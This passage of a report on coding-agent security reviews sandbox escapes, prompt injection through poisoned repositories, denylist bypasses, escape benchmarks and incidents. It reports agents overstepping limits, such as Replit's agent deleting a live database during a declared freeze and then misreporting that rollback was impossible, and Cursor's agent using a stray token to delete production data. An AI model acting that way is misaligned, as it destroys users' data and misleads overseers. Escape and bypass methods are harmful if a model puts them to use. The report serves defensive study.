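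OpenAI has a point about the default, since Lisichkin's demonstration on Codex needed network access, which is normally off, and the Cursor version needed a similar change. However, people change such settings for ordinary reasons. A project that keeps its database in a Docker container won't run properly until the agent can use Docker, and many users will allow that without realising how much else it permits.

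AkitaOnRails' *AI-Jail* (2026) explains that the developer of an open sandboxing tool changed its default. Since July, the tool has given agents access to Docker only if the user asks for it, and it then displays a warning. Docker's documentation advises that only trusted users should control the service, as the Gemini CLI team's answer also implies. A non-programmer who asks an agent for a to-do list almost certainly hasn't read that page, though a programmer may have.

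### Google's downgrades and the missing CVE numbers

Google accepted both Antigravity findings as valid vulnerabilities but lowered their severity because it considered them difficult to exploit. An attacker would need social engineering, or a user who trusts a repository that contains an indirect prompt injection. Google didn't patch either flaw, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*.

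Pillar replied that trusting a poisoned repository is the everyday risk that coding agents introduce. Google is right that the attack needs the user's help, and the model might also ignore the injected instruction. But programmers routinely open other people's projects. Users of vibe-coding platforms do the equivalent when they start from a template or accept a friend's shared project, and they are even less likely to notice a hidden instruction.

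Google's view of such flaws also varies. In January 2026, Pillar reported another Antigravity flaw, in which a file-search tool accepted unsafe input and let an attacker run code before Secure Mode's restrictions took effect. Google fixed it in February, according to daily.dev's *Google fixes critical RCE flaw in AI based Antigravity tool*.

| Product | Misplaced trust | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
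| Antigravity | A policy that allowed whatever it didn't forbid | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity |
| Antigravity | A task file in the workspace | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity |
| Codex | The name of a Git command | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.95.0 and paid a bounty |
| Cursor | The copy of Python in the workspace | Cursor fixed it in version 3.1.2 (CVE-2026-73217) |
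| Cursor | Hook settings in the workspace | Cursor fixed it in version 3.0.0 (CVE-2026-48124) |
| Cursor | Git settings in an unexpected place | Cursor fixed it in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI | Docker's background service | Cursor fixed it; OpenAI paid but called it informational; the Gemini CLI team pointed to its documentation |

Counting CVEs is a poor way to compare products because vendors disagree about what deserves a CVE number. *BadVibes* (2026), a set of slides from the Black Hat security conference, lists command-injection flaws, in which text that should be data becomes part of a command. It counts 21 reports across 11 coding tools, but at most five CVE numbers. Claude Code had four reports and two CVEs, while Cursor had three reports and Amazon's Kiro had four, but neither had any CVEs. Having more CVEs may therefore mean that a vendor discloses more.

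Microsoft did acknowledge a flaw of this type in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio 2022. Rashidi lists it as CVE-2025-53773, with a severity of 7.8 and a fix in version 17.14.12.

### Before the user has trusted the project

When a user first opens a project, many coding tools ask whether they trust it. The project's code shouldn't run until they say yes. Claude Code has had two flaws that took effect before the user answered.

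Before version 1.0.111, starting Claude Code in a project's folder could let the project run its own code before the user accepted the trust dialog. This flaw, CVE-2025-59536, has a severity score of 8.8. A second flaw, CVE-2026-21852, let a malicious repository send out data, such as the user's Anthropic API key, while Claude Code was loading the repository. It has a severity score of 7.5, and Anthropic fixed it in version 2.0.65.

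Rashidi compares the first flaw to a race in which an action happens before the check that should precede it. Google's argument about difficulty wouldn't apply to either flaw, because the victim didn't have to trust anything. A user who opened a stranger's project, read the dialog and decided against trusting it could already have lost the key.

Running the whole tool inside a container or virtual machine, as Anthropic recommends for unattended work, gives some protection against this type of flaw because the boundary exists before the tool opens the project. It would have protected the user's other files from the code-execution flaw, but not necessarily the API key, which Claude Code needs to contact the model, unless a proxy kept the key outside.

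### Two disputed boundaries in Claude Cowork

Claude Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, and two reports in July 2026 described ways around its protections. The attacker starts from a different place in each, but the reports are easy to confuse because headlines called both escapes.

The security company Armadin examined Cowork on Windows. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) explains that Cowork normally runs each command in the virtual machine as a new user with few rights. An attacker who could already run code on the laptop could make Cowork run commands as root instead, and escape the small sandbox around each command into the rest of the virtual machine. The attacker could also override the list of permitted websites, letting the virtual machine send data anywhere. Armadin confirmed this on version 1.9255.2.0.

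Anthropic doesn't consider it a security issue, because the attacker must already be running code on the laptop. This objection is fairly strong, since such an attacker can usually read the user's files without Cowork, and the code enters the virtual machine from outside, which is the opposite of a sandbox escape.

Armadin's concern makes more sense as one about concealment. Security software can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, so an intruder could use the machine to hide activity that the software would otherwise detect. This matters much more to a company that monitors its computers than to a bowl shop's owner who doesn't.

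A flaw that requires the attacker to already have code on the laptop can still matter if it gives them more control over the machine. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-44470* (2026) describes a high-severity flaw in the Cowork service on Windows. The service ran under SYSTEM, an account with more power than an ordinary administrator's, and a user with normal rights could exploit it to gain higher ones. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.3834.0.

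A third case is closer to Armadin's. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-7574 Detail*, Claude Desktop on the Mac checked that the virtual machine's disk image was present and had the right version label, but not whether anyone had altered its contents. An attacker running code as the user could change the image and have their code run each time the virtual machine started. The flaw received a CVE number even though the attacker needed much the same starting point as in Armadin's report. Organisations other than the vendor can assign CVE numbers, so this doesn't settle the dispute, but it does show that not everyone applies Anthropic's test.

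The other July report, from Accomplish AI, describes a real escape, which its researchers named SharedRoot. They started with code inside Cowork's virtual machine on a Mac and used a flaw in the guest's Linux kernel, CVE-2026-46331, to become root there. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* explains that root could reach a writable share of the Mac's files, including SSH keys and cloud credentials.

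The virtual machine already had access to the Mac's files far beyond the folder the user had selected, so the attack didn't require a flaw in Apple's virtualization software. Only the guest's own account system kept the agent away from those files. Firecracker assumes that the guest kernel is hostile, and a design based on that assumption would not give the guest access to the whole disk. If the Mac had shared only the selected folder, an attacker with root in the guest could have reached little beyond that folder.

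Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 Mac users ran Cowork locally and were exposed. This figure counts potential victims. The researchers carried out the attack themselves, so the attack isn't evidence that Claude escaped on its own initiative.

Linux's developers fixed the kernel flaw in mid-June, over a month before the report, but the fix doesn't protect the virtual machine until its own kernel is replaced. Fadilpašić (2026), in *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot*, calls Anthropic's response a partial mitigation. Cowork now runs in the cloud by default, which keeps its code away from the Mac's disk. SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* reported in late July that local users remained exposed, and that Accomplish AI advised them to restrict which folders Cowork could access.

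### An approved server that carries data out

Vercel Sandbox can restrict its microVMs to approved domains. On October 12, 2026, the security startup AIR published a way around that restriction. A program in the sandbox could send an approved server a specially made certificate, a digital document used to establish identity. While handling the certificate, the approved server would contact an attacker's server and pass on data from the sandbox.

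AIR's co-founder, Niv Hoffman, said that everything looks fine from inside the sandbox because the sandbox never contacts the attacker directly (Smalley, 2026, *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*). He said Vercel needed time because it wasn't yet clear how to fix the flaw. AIR thought the flaw had existed for a long time. It had found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw, but couldn't rule that out. Vercel didn't immediately respond to Smalley.

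The microVM's boundary held, as the virtual machine's did in the reported upload attack on Claude Cowork. Whether the incident counts as a sandbox escape depends on what the sandbox was supposed to prevent. Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* had already argued that untrusted code needs only "one network path that the security model failed to account for". It mentions earlier failures of this kind, including an empty allowlist that permitted everything and a policy checker that parsed a domain name differently from the proxy behind it.

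Vercel's documentation also acknowledges that, by default, the filter checks only the domain name given when an encrypted connection opens, not which site the connection is then used to reach. Large hosting companies serve many customers' sites from the same machines. Many of these companies reject requests for a site that doesn't match the domain name given at the start, but Vercel says its firewall doesn't. An owner who has approved one site may therefore have approved some of the other sites on the same machines.

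Vercel had offered a $1 million pool for flaws in the product in a challenge that closed by September 1. It paid only for live demonstrations that broke a boundary, which keeps out speculative reports. If AIR is right about the flaw's age, the flaw was present throughout the challenge, and the bounty didn't lead to a fix. Bounties are still worthwhile, but a completed bounty challenge is limited evidence that a sandbox has no flaws.

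### Flaws in container software and kernels

Containers have a longer record of failures, most of which have nothing to do with AI. The best-known recent example is CVE-2024-21626 in runc, the program that starts containers for Docker and many other products. runc left open a reference to a folder on the host, which a specially prepared container could use to reach the host's files. The maintainers patched it in early 2024. Even a platform with perfectly chosen namespaces and filters would have been vulnerable, because the mistake was in runc, which sets them up.

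Each feature added to containers brings more software that can fail. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit gives containers access to graphics processors. At the 2025 Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin, researchers demonstrated a flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2025-23266. At the 2026 contest, two of three attempts against it succeeded using new flaws.

Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* notes that an attacker would first need some access to a container, but a successful attack could then expose the host. On a platform that runs strangers' code, every customer has that access. Most web apps don't need a graphics processor, so a platform can avoid this risk by leaving the toolkit out of ordinary sandboxes.

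Kernel flaws also continue to appear. A flaw like the one behind SharedRoot is more serious in a host's kernel, because code in an ordinary container could use it to take control of the host. At Pwn2Own Berlin in 2026, contestants gained higher privileges on Red Hat's version of Linux four times, once with the help of a known flaw. Those attacks targeted workstations, and a container's system-call filter might have blocked some of them.

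Virtual machines can also be breached. One contestant earned $200,000 for an exploit of VMware ESXi, a widely used product for running virtual machines, that crossed from one customer's machine to another's. ESXi is much larger than Firecracker, so the result doesn't directly apply to it, but microVMs don't guarantee isolation either, despite their good record.

### Coding agents at Pwn2Own

Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative runs Pwn2Own, which pays researchers to attack widely used products in front of judges. Its Berlin event in May 2026 was the first to have a separate category for coding agents, which *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* (Childs, 2026) had described in March.

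The organisers defined a vulnerability more strictly than many headlines do. A contestant had to attack through something they controlled, such as a web page or a repository, while the agent was doing a common task. Persuading a model to say something forbidden counted only if it crossed a security boundary, and attacks that needed an unsafe mode without permission checks didn't count. By accepting attacks through a repository, the organisers treated a poisoned repository as a realistic threat, which supports Pillar's side of the argument with Google.

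The results below come from the daily reports by Childs (2026), in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*. A known flaw is one that the vendor or another researcher had already found.

| Target | Attempts | Successes with new flaws | Successes with known flaws | Failures | Prize money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | $90,000 |
| Claude Code and Claude Desktop | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | $70,000 |
| Cursor | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | $45,000 |

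Ten of the 11 attempts worked, but this success rate doesn't estimate an ordinary attack's chance of success, because the teams were experts who had prepared in advance and Trend Micro had to choose among a record number of submissions. The table doesn't rank the products either, because researchers choose their targets and credit for a shared discovery depends on the random order of attempts.

At least two of the flaws, one in Codex and one in Claude Code, still worked when demonstrated on stage, even though the vendors already knew about them. Until a vendor fixes a reported flaw, users are protected only as long as other people don't know about it.

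Trend Micro traces the problems in all three products to similar causes. Agents rely on common developer tools that have gained many powerful features over the years, and they ask users to accept risks they may not be able to judge. This fits well with Pillar's findings about Git, editor tasks and Docker. Full details of the flaws from the contest weren't public when Trend Micro wrote, so outsiders couldn't check how close the match was.

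The prizes roughly reflect how hard the organisers expected each target to be and how much damage a successful attack could do. The largest award for attacking a coding agent was $40,000, for an attack on Codex that used a single flaw. An escape from the sandbox in Microsoft's Edge browser required four flaws and earned $175,000. Browser makers have spent many more years on their sandboxes than the makers of coding agents, who have had only a few.

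The category returned at Pwn2Own Ireland in October 2026 with similar rules (Childs, 2026, *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026*). Contestants broke into Codex on the first day (Antipov, 2026, *Pwn2Own за один день взломал Galaxy S26, Codex, Oracle AI Database*). The contest produced 98 new flaws and $1,262,000 in prizes across all categories, including phones and printers (Gibson, 2026, *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own*). OpenAI had almost five months to deal with the flaws from Berlin, so the new attack on Codex probably used a different flaw.

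## Controlled tests of sandboxes and command filters

Unlike a contest such as Pwn2Own, a controlled test can measure how often a barrier fails, though only under the conditions tested. Researchers choose the weakness or task beforehand, give it to several agents under the same conditions, and repeat the test.

### Eighteen containers with planted weaknesses

SandboxEscapeBench tests whether AI models can break out of badly protected containers. Its developers, at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, planted one known weakness in each of 18 tasks. Four of the weaknesses are in software that manages groups of containers, eight are in the software and settings that run a single container, and six involve the kernel (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026, *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*).

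Each container runs inside a virtual machine, and a file with a secret string is stored in the virtual machine but outside the container. A model succeeds only if it submits that string. A model that escapes the container is still inside the virtual machine, so the researchers' computers stay safe. The model gets a command line, usually as root, and a prompt that tells it to escape but doesn't name the weakness. In the first round, each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) per attempt.

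An expert rated each task by how long a security professional would need, and two others checked the ratings. The results below are for the two best models in the first round, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

| Difficulty | Tasks | Typical weakness | Success of the two best models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 6 | A container with far too many rights, or with access to Docker's controls or the host's folders | High; Opus 4.5's overall score implies all 30 attempts |
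| 3 | 7 | A dangerous extra permission, or a known flaw in the container software or an old kernel | 40 percent |
| 4 | 2 | Flaws in Kubernetes that take several steps to exploit | None |
| 5 | 3 | Flaws that require deep knowledge of the kernel or the container software | None |

The easiest tasks matter most in practice because they involve weaknesses that developers often create themselves for convenience. In Pillar's reports, for example, access to Docker's controls undermined three coding agents' sandboxes.

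A low score doesn't always mean a model lacked the skill. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27 percent of its attempts, compared with 50 percent for the older GPT-5, but in 92 percent of its failures it stopped before using its whole budget. In many attempts it also objected or asked for authorisation partway through. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount, and many attempts cost only about a dollar.

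Soon after publication, the researchers tested newer models with 100 million tokens per attempt. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once, so the public tasks can no longer be used to measure further progress. It still failed 14 times, or about 16 percent of the time if it made all 90 attempts. The improvement over the first round comes partly from better models and partly from a token budget 40 times as large, and the main comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

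In all 14 of those failures, the model had crashed its own sandbox. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because it would attract attention and end the attack. That is reasonable for measuring escapes, but on a platform where many customers' containers share a kernel, an attack that crashes the kernel takes all their apps offline.

The benchmark tests escapes from misconfigured or unpatched containers. It excludes attacks on the virtual machine itself, so it doesn't show whether Mythos Preview could escape a microVM. The kernel flaws became public between 2016 and 2022, and an up-to-date host would have none of them. The models were told to escape, and nobody was monitoring them, so the success rates don't estimate how often an agent would escape during ordinary coding work.

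The closest evidence for virtual machines is the Trail of Bits test, in which one researcher gave one model a single computer to attack. The model first escaped the ordinary virtual machine through known flaws that the computer's older version of Linux hadn't fixed. After the researcher updated the software, the model found new flaws. It did not escape Firecracker, but it froze the host. The test had no fixed number of trials, so it shows what is possible but not how often it happens.

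SandboxEscapeBench also shows how easily people overlook escape routes. During development, models escaped by four routes that its designers hadn't planned. Two used the virtual machine's default login details, and two used a different kernel flaw from the intended one. The designers closed these routes, but unlike most people who set up containers, they were specialists looking for escapes.

### What a command filter misses

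Many coding agents compare each command with a denylist before running it. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, collected 1,709 such lists from GitHub projects that use Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode. They built a tool, ShellSieve, to test whether an agent could use an unlisted command to do what a list was meant to prevent.

ShellSieve covers seven operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting and copying files, and changing their permissions or owners. A language model reads the documentation for each command on a standard Linux system and suggests how the command might perform one of these operations. To remove wrong suggestions, ShellSieve tries each one in a sandbox and checks the result, for example by looking for a marker from a test file in the command's output. The whole evaluation took three hours and cost $25 in model usage.

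Of the lists meant to block a given operation, between 69.0 and 98.6 percent missed at least one command that could perform it, depending on the operation. Claude Code's auto mode has a built-in list that flags commands for review if they can run arbitrary code, but even this list lacked a standard tool that can do so. Chen and Lin reported the omission to Anthropic.

Short public guides to the missed commands usually mention the operation the list is meant to block, so these commands are rarely obscure tricks. People who write the lists tend to forget less popular commands, and they probably leave out some versatile ones because agents need them for ordinary work. A list would need 217 more commands on average to block file reading completely, and blocking them all would presumably stop a lot of legitimate work.

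"Fragile" is a strict label. If a list blocks one command that deletes files, Chen and Lin assume that its author wanted to prevent all deletion. Some authors may only have wanted to prevent a common accident, and their lists may do that well. About 95 percent of the lists also come from projects with fewer than 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, so many may be personal experiments. However, ShellSieve can miss alternatives, which would make the true share higher. It also didn't test network commands.

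Suppose the bowl shop's owner keeps a payment key in a settings file and uses a filter to block the six best-known commands for displaying files. The filter checks only the text of a command before it runs, so the agent can still display the file with a command that isn't on the list. The agent can also write a program that reads the file, because the filter checks only the command that starts the program.

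A kernel rule takes effect later, when a program tries to open the file. All seven commands and the agent's own program have to open the file through the kernel, so a single rule can block them all. The rule doesn't cover helper programs outside the sandbox, such as Docker's service. But its author only has to identify the file, while the filter's author has to think of every command that could read it.

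A denylist is weak evidence of security, but it is still worth having against accidents because it takes little effort to add and can prevent familiar mistakes.

### Harmless requests and unrequested actions

An agent can also do damage with an action that both the filter and the kernel permit. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Overeager Coding Agents*, using ordinary requests and no attacker. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains two junk files, two project files and the only copy of some live credentials. Three of the four agents deleted the credentials.

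The benchmark has 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. Fixed rules check each run for actions outside the request, such as deleting the wrong file or reading a sensitive one. The table gives the share of runs with at least one such action for the three models tested in all four agents.

| Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
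| Codex | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands, an open-source agent | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

The upper figure of 17.1 percent in Rashidi's survey comes from a smaller experiment. The researchers ran 76 scenarios in Claude Code with and without a passage stating what the agent was allowed to touch. Removing the passage raised the rate from zero to 17.1 percent with GLM-4.6 and from 3.9 to 21.1 percent with MiniMax-M2.7.

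A passage about permissions may not solve the problem in general. The researchers selected those scenarios by hand, and in the larger, more varied set the passage made a difference of only 2.6 points with GLM-4.6. A benchmark that always includes such a passage can also make agents look more careful than they are, because real users rarely write one.

OpenHands did best in the table, which Qu and colleagues attribute to its asking before it continues. A follow-up study, *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), complicates that explanation. It found unrequested actions in 19.5 percent of 10,000 runs, with rates ranging from 4.8 percent for Gemini CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex to 57.2 percent for OpenHands with GLM-5.

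The follow-up used a different set of models, included more of the scenarios that had already caused trouble, and added small pressures to the requests. It also counted unexpected new files as violations. For these reasons, its rates don't estimate everyday behaviour. But if an agent looks safest in one test and worst in another, neither result is grounds for assuming it is safe.

The automatic rules also make mistakes. When the researchers rechecked 50 runs from the first study by hand, they found that the rules had caught every real violation, but about a quarter of the flagged runs were false alarms, all from one type of scenario.

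A sandbox can't prevent most of these actions, because the agent needs the same permissions for its real work. An agent allowed to delete junk from the workspace can also delete the credentials next to it. The kernel can check which file a program is trying to delete, but it has no information about which files the user wanted to keep.

The sandbox does limit how far the mistake can spread. It can stop the tidying agent from also cleaning up the user's home folder, and a snapshot can restore the deleted file. Keeping live credentials out of the workspace also helps. In one of the follow-up's scenarios, all four agents copied a database's real login details into files or records while moving its contents. A credential proxy would have given them only placeholders to copy.

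### Designs that nobody compares

These experiments test containers, filters and agents separately. In the July 2026 survey of 39 papers, Rashidi found five that mainly concern isolation and six that concern access control, meaning rules about which actions an agent may take. Each paper tests its own design against its own set of attacks. None compares an isolation design with an access-control design on the same test, so platform developers can't tell from these papers which would stop more attacks or whether they need both.

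Rashidi identifies four other gaps. Researchers don't retest their defences with the bypasses that ShellSieve finds. They study files that change after a check separately from tools that change after approval, although the two problems are similar. They assume that whoever writes a policy writes it correctly, although the denylists are evidence against this. No access-control paper in the survey deals with actions that an agent is allowed to take but that nobody requested.

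The survey's search wasn't exhaustive, and Rashidi acknowledges that a missing comparison may exist outside the 39 papers. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) is a partial comparison outside that set. It examined five products on one Linux server with their default settings. Three use microVMs, and the other two are gVisor and Daytona, which uses ordinary containers.

The first test covered 28 places where a sandbox might reveal details of its host. Of the three microVM products, E2B and Microsandbox revealed none and Arrakis revealed one. gVisor revealed two, and Daytona revealed ten, including the serial numbers of the host's disks. Such details can help an attacker choose an exploit, but they don't themselves let code escape.

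The products also differed in ways that their basic design doesn't explain. E2B's microVM process could use only 55 of the host's system calls and gVisor's Sentry 84, while Microsandbox, which also uses microVMs, had no system-call filter. Daytona started its containers in a privileged mode that turns off Docker's usual filter. Updates varied even more. The projects behind the sandboxes generally released fixes on the day a flaw became public, but some products still used versions more than a year old.

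Andronchik and Lokhmakov didn't try to escape from any of the products, and they declined to rank them. They also assumed a single customer running code on its own server, so they didn't test whether one tenant could reach another, which is a central question for a vibe-coding platform.

### A test that would compare them

Rashidi suggests running several isolation and access-control designs against the same weaknesses, such as those in SandboxEscapeBench, and replaying the unrequested actions against access-control systems. This would be a good start, but most attacks on container weaknesses would fail against a microVM because it has its own kernel. A fairer test would have every design protect the same things and let the attacker choose the method.

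The test could include a fake key outside the workspace, a file that must not change, a forbidden server and a neighbouring customer's sandbox. It would then compare a command filter, Landlock rules, a carefully configured container, gVisor and Firecracker, with an unprotected machine as the baseline. Each would get the same workspace and network rules. Otherwise, a weak sandbox could outperform a strong one only because its policy was stricter. A second round could add an egress proxy to each design to measure how much it helps.

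Every design would face the same four kinds of work:

- ordinary requests, such as the to-do list and the bowl shop
- harmless requests that tempt the agent to do too much
- a package that tries to steal the key and send it to the forbidden server
- a capable model with instructions to escape

Researchers would run each combination twice, once with the product's default settings and once with all patches applied and stricter settings. They would record which protected resources the code reached, whether the host crashed, and how many apps worked at the end. Counting the working apps is essential because a sandbox that blocked everything would otherwise score best.

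Five attempts per task would be too few, because a design that survives all five could still have a true failure rate as high as 45 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1 percent takes about 300 attempts without a failure. The microVM tests would also need dedicated physical machines, cut off from other networks, and someone to restart them. The researcher at Trail of Bits had to reboot the computer by hand whenever the model froze it.

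## Incidents: what happened when generated code had too much authority

Most of the incidents below caused damage through access that the code already had. Someone had usually granted that access months earlier, often without realizing it, whereas in a controlled test the researchers decide what the code can access.

### An altered project on a reporter's laptop

The builder Orchids, which has since closed, had a desktop app that ran projects on the user's own computer. In a demonstration reported in February 2026, security researcher Etizaz Mohsin used the app to take over a BBC reporter's laptop. The reporter had used Orchids to make a game, according to *Cyber* (2026), a bulletin from the British accountancy body ICAEW. ARY News' *Hacker Seized Laptop Through AI App With Zero Clicks* (2026) adds that the game was a test project on a spare machine.

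Mohsin got into the project and added one line to its code, which Orchids then ran on the laptop. The reporter didn't have to click anything. Hill, in *Vibe Coding Platform Security Flaw Allows Zero-Click Hack*, explains that such platforms have extensive access to the computer's files because they run the code locally.

The line changed the laptop's wallpaper and created a file that read "Joe is hacked", but the reporter lost nothing. A thief with the same access could have copied the reporter's documents. Hill also mentions spying through the camera and microphone, though some operating systems require the user's permission first.

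A proper check on who could edit the project would have stopped this attack. A sandbox around the running project would have been more useful, because it would also limit the damage from a harmful line introduced by a malicious package or a prompt injection. With access only to the workspace, Mohsin's line could have ruined the game but not affected the rest of the laptop. Asking the reporter to review the code would have helped little, since one line is easy to miss among the thousands that a model writes.

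Hill reports that Mohsin tried to warn Orchids for weeks. The company eventually replied that it might have "missed" his messages because it received so many. Orchids claimed to have about a million users and reportedly had fewer than ten employees. Digital Watch's *Security flaws expose ‘vibe-coding’ AI platform Orchids to easy hacking* described the weaknesses as unresolved and blamed the platform's login and input checks. The other reports don't confirm that cause.

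Hill cites experts who recommend running such tools on a separate computer with disposable accounts. That would work, but Prasakis's survey suggests few people do it.

### One database for testing and live data at Replit

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had spent nine days building an app with the agent. The agent's commands ran on Replit's machines, so his laptop was never at risk.

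The agent had full access to the live records because Replit at the time gave each app a single database for both development and live use. SaaStr says it never imagined that the development and live databases were the same. The deleted database held 1,206 records on executives and more than 1,190 on companies.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the app, and had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. But the freeze existed only in the conversation, and the platform did not enforce it.

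The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function couldn't restore the data. Nolan (2025) reports in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* that Lemkin recovered the data manually. He told her that he should have challenged the agent's answer.

Separate databases would have prevented the deletion, but a stronger sandbox wouldn't have, because the agent was supposed to use the database.

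Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that the agent had deleted production data during development and said this "should never be possible". According to SFist (2025), he offered Lemkin a refund and announced that Replit would separate the databases and improve rollback. Replit also planned a mode in which users could discuss ideas with the agent without letting it change anything. SaaStr welcomed the planned mode but doubted that it would enforce a freeze. NDTV reported that Masad also promised a post-mortem, but Replit doesn't seem to have published one.

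Replit's current documentation says that the agent can't modify the production database. For most apps it can read the live data, but only through a read-only copy. When the owner publishes a new version, Replit warns about changes that could remove data, offers a test on a copy of the production system, and waits for approval before applying them.

This is a real boundary, unlike the freeze, and it is close to the policy suggested earlier for the bowl shop. It still relies on the owner in places. If the agent renames a column and the owner doesn't confirm that it is a rename, Replit drops the column's data. The rule covers the database that Replit manages. If an app uses another company's database, the agent's rights presumably depend on the login details the owner has stored.

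Under Replit's earlier system, copying an app also copied its database connection, so the original, the copy and both published versions could use the same data. Replit shut down the last of these shared databases on June 8, 2026, almost 11 months after Lemkin lost his records.

### A forgotten token at PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental businesses. On April 24, 2026, Cursor's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing. The founder, Crane, describes what happened next in the post *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

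The agent found that some login details didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a storage disk rented from the hosting company Railway. It searched for a token that would authorize this, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the volume through Railway's API. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the production database.

Somebody had left the token in a file that the agent could open. PocketOS had created the token to manage domain names, but it had the permissions of the company's whole Railway account. Crane says he did not know that it could delete data.

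The next morning, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day rebuilding the missing records from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the database. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account, Abdelwahab writes that the customer got all of its data back. The lasting loss was therefore mostly time and trust, although more than 30 hours is a long time for a small business to go without an answer.

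Crane and Railway disagree about two of the causes. Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be restricted at all. Abdelwahab replies that customers could limit a token to one workspace or project, but admits that the token creation page didn't make this obvious. Crane also complains that Railway kept its backups in the same volume as the data. Abdelwahab says the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps further copies offsite in case of disaster. The recovery supports this claim, but customers can't include a backup in their recovery plans if they can't see it or find out whether it still exists.

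A token limited to domain names would have stopped the deletion, and one limited to the staging environment probably would have too. A sandbox could have hidden the file with the token if the file was outside the workspace, but Crane doesn't say where it was. An egress allowlist would probably have made no difference, because the agent was working on a system hosted by Railway and the list would have had to include Railway.

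Railway instead began holding volumes deleted through its API for 48 hours, according to its *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated May 1. Its dashboard already did this so that customers could change their minds, but the API had deleted volumes at once. Abdelwahab says the company now delays the deletion of backups as well.

Crane wanted a confirmation that an agent couldn't complete alone, such as a text message to the owner. That would have stopped this deletion, but it would also stop the automatic scripts that many companies use to delete old volumes. A delay lets those scripts keep working and doesn't require anyone to judge a technical request, but the owner has to notice the loss within two days. It also covers only whole volumes, so it wouldn't help if an agent deleted the records inside a database, as happened to Lemkin.

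Railway had some warning. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on its support forum, another customer reported losing a volume through the API on April 13, eleven days before PocketOS did. A Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. That answer is hard to reconcile with the statement that Railway keeps offsite copies for every customer.

Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's newer connection for AI tools, which issues short-lived tokens for the projects the user selects. He says its fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, but an agent can still misuse a tool it is allowed to use. The connection also does nothing about an old token still on the disk.

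### An install script on programmers' computers

Nx is a set of tools for building JavaScript projects, with about six million installations a week. On August 26, 2025, attackers published malicious versions of several Nx packages, which stayed on npm for about four hours. They had first stolen Nx's publishing token through a flaw in the project's automated workflows, according to its post-mortem, *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025).

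The attackers' script could run without an AI model being involved. Anyone who installed one of these versions with install scripts enabled also ran the script, whether they typed the command themselves or let an agent run it. Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* records that an Nx extension for Visual Studio Code had been installing malicious versions automatically, so some people got them without doing either.

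On a computer with no sandbox, the script had full user privileges. CNCF TAG Security's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack Leading to Credentials Leak* lists what the script looked for, including SSH keys, GitHub tokens, environment variables and cryptocurrency wallets. Its privileges also allowed it to start AI tools already installed on the computer, such as Claude and Gemini, and it tried to use them.

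The script uploaded what it found to more than 1,400 public GitHub repositories. Two days later, attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make some victims' private repositories public. GitHub helped take leaked repositories offline, but this couldn't remove copies others had already made.

Installing the packages in a sandbox without secrets would have prevented most of the theft. Allowing connections only to approved domains might not have, because the script sent the data to GitHub, which many programming projects need. The script used the user's GitHub login to upload the data, so the upload would have failed in a sandbox without that login.

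Attackers still use install scripts, even though npm 12 blocks them by default. SC Media's *Jscrambler npm package version 8.14.0 contained a malicious infostealer* (2026) describes a malicious version of the Jscrambler package that appeared on July 11, 2026, three days after npm's change. Its install script collected cloud credentials, browser data and the settings of AI coding tools. SC Media says the attack bypassed npm's recent protections but doesn't explain how. Older versions of npm still run install scripts, so people who hadn't upgraded were presumably exposed. The malware contacted fixed IP addresses and the Tor anonymity network, and a domain allowlist would normally block both.

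### A laboratory's test environment

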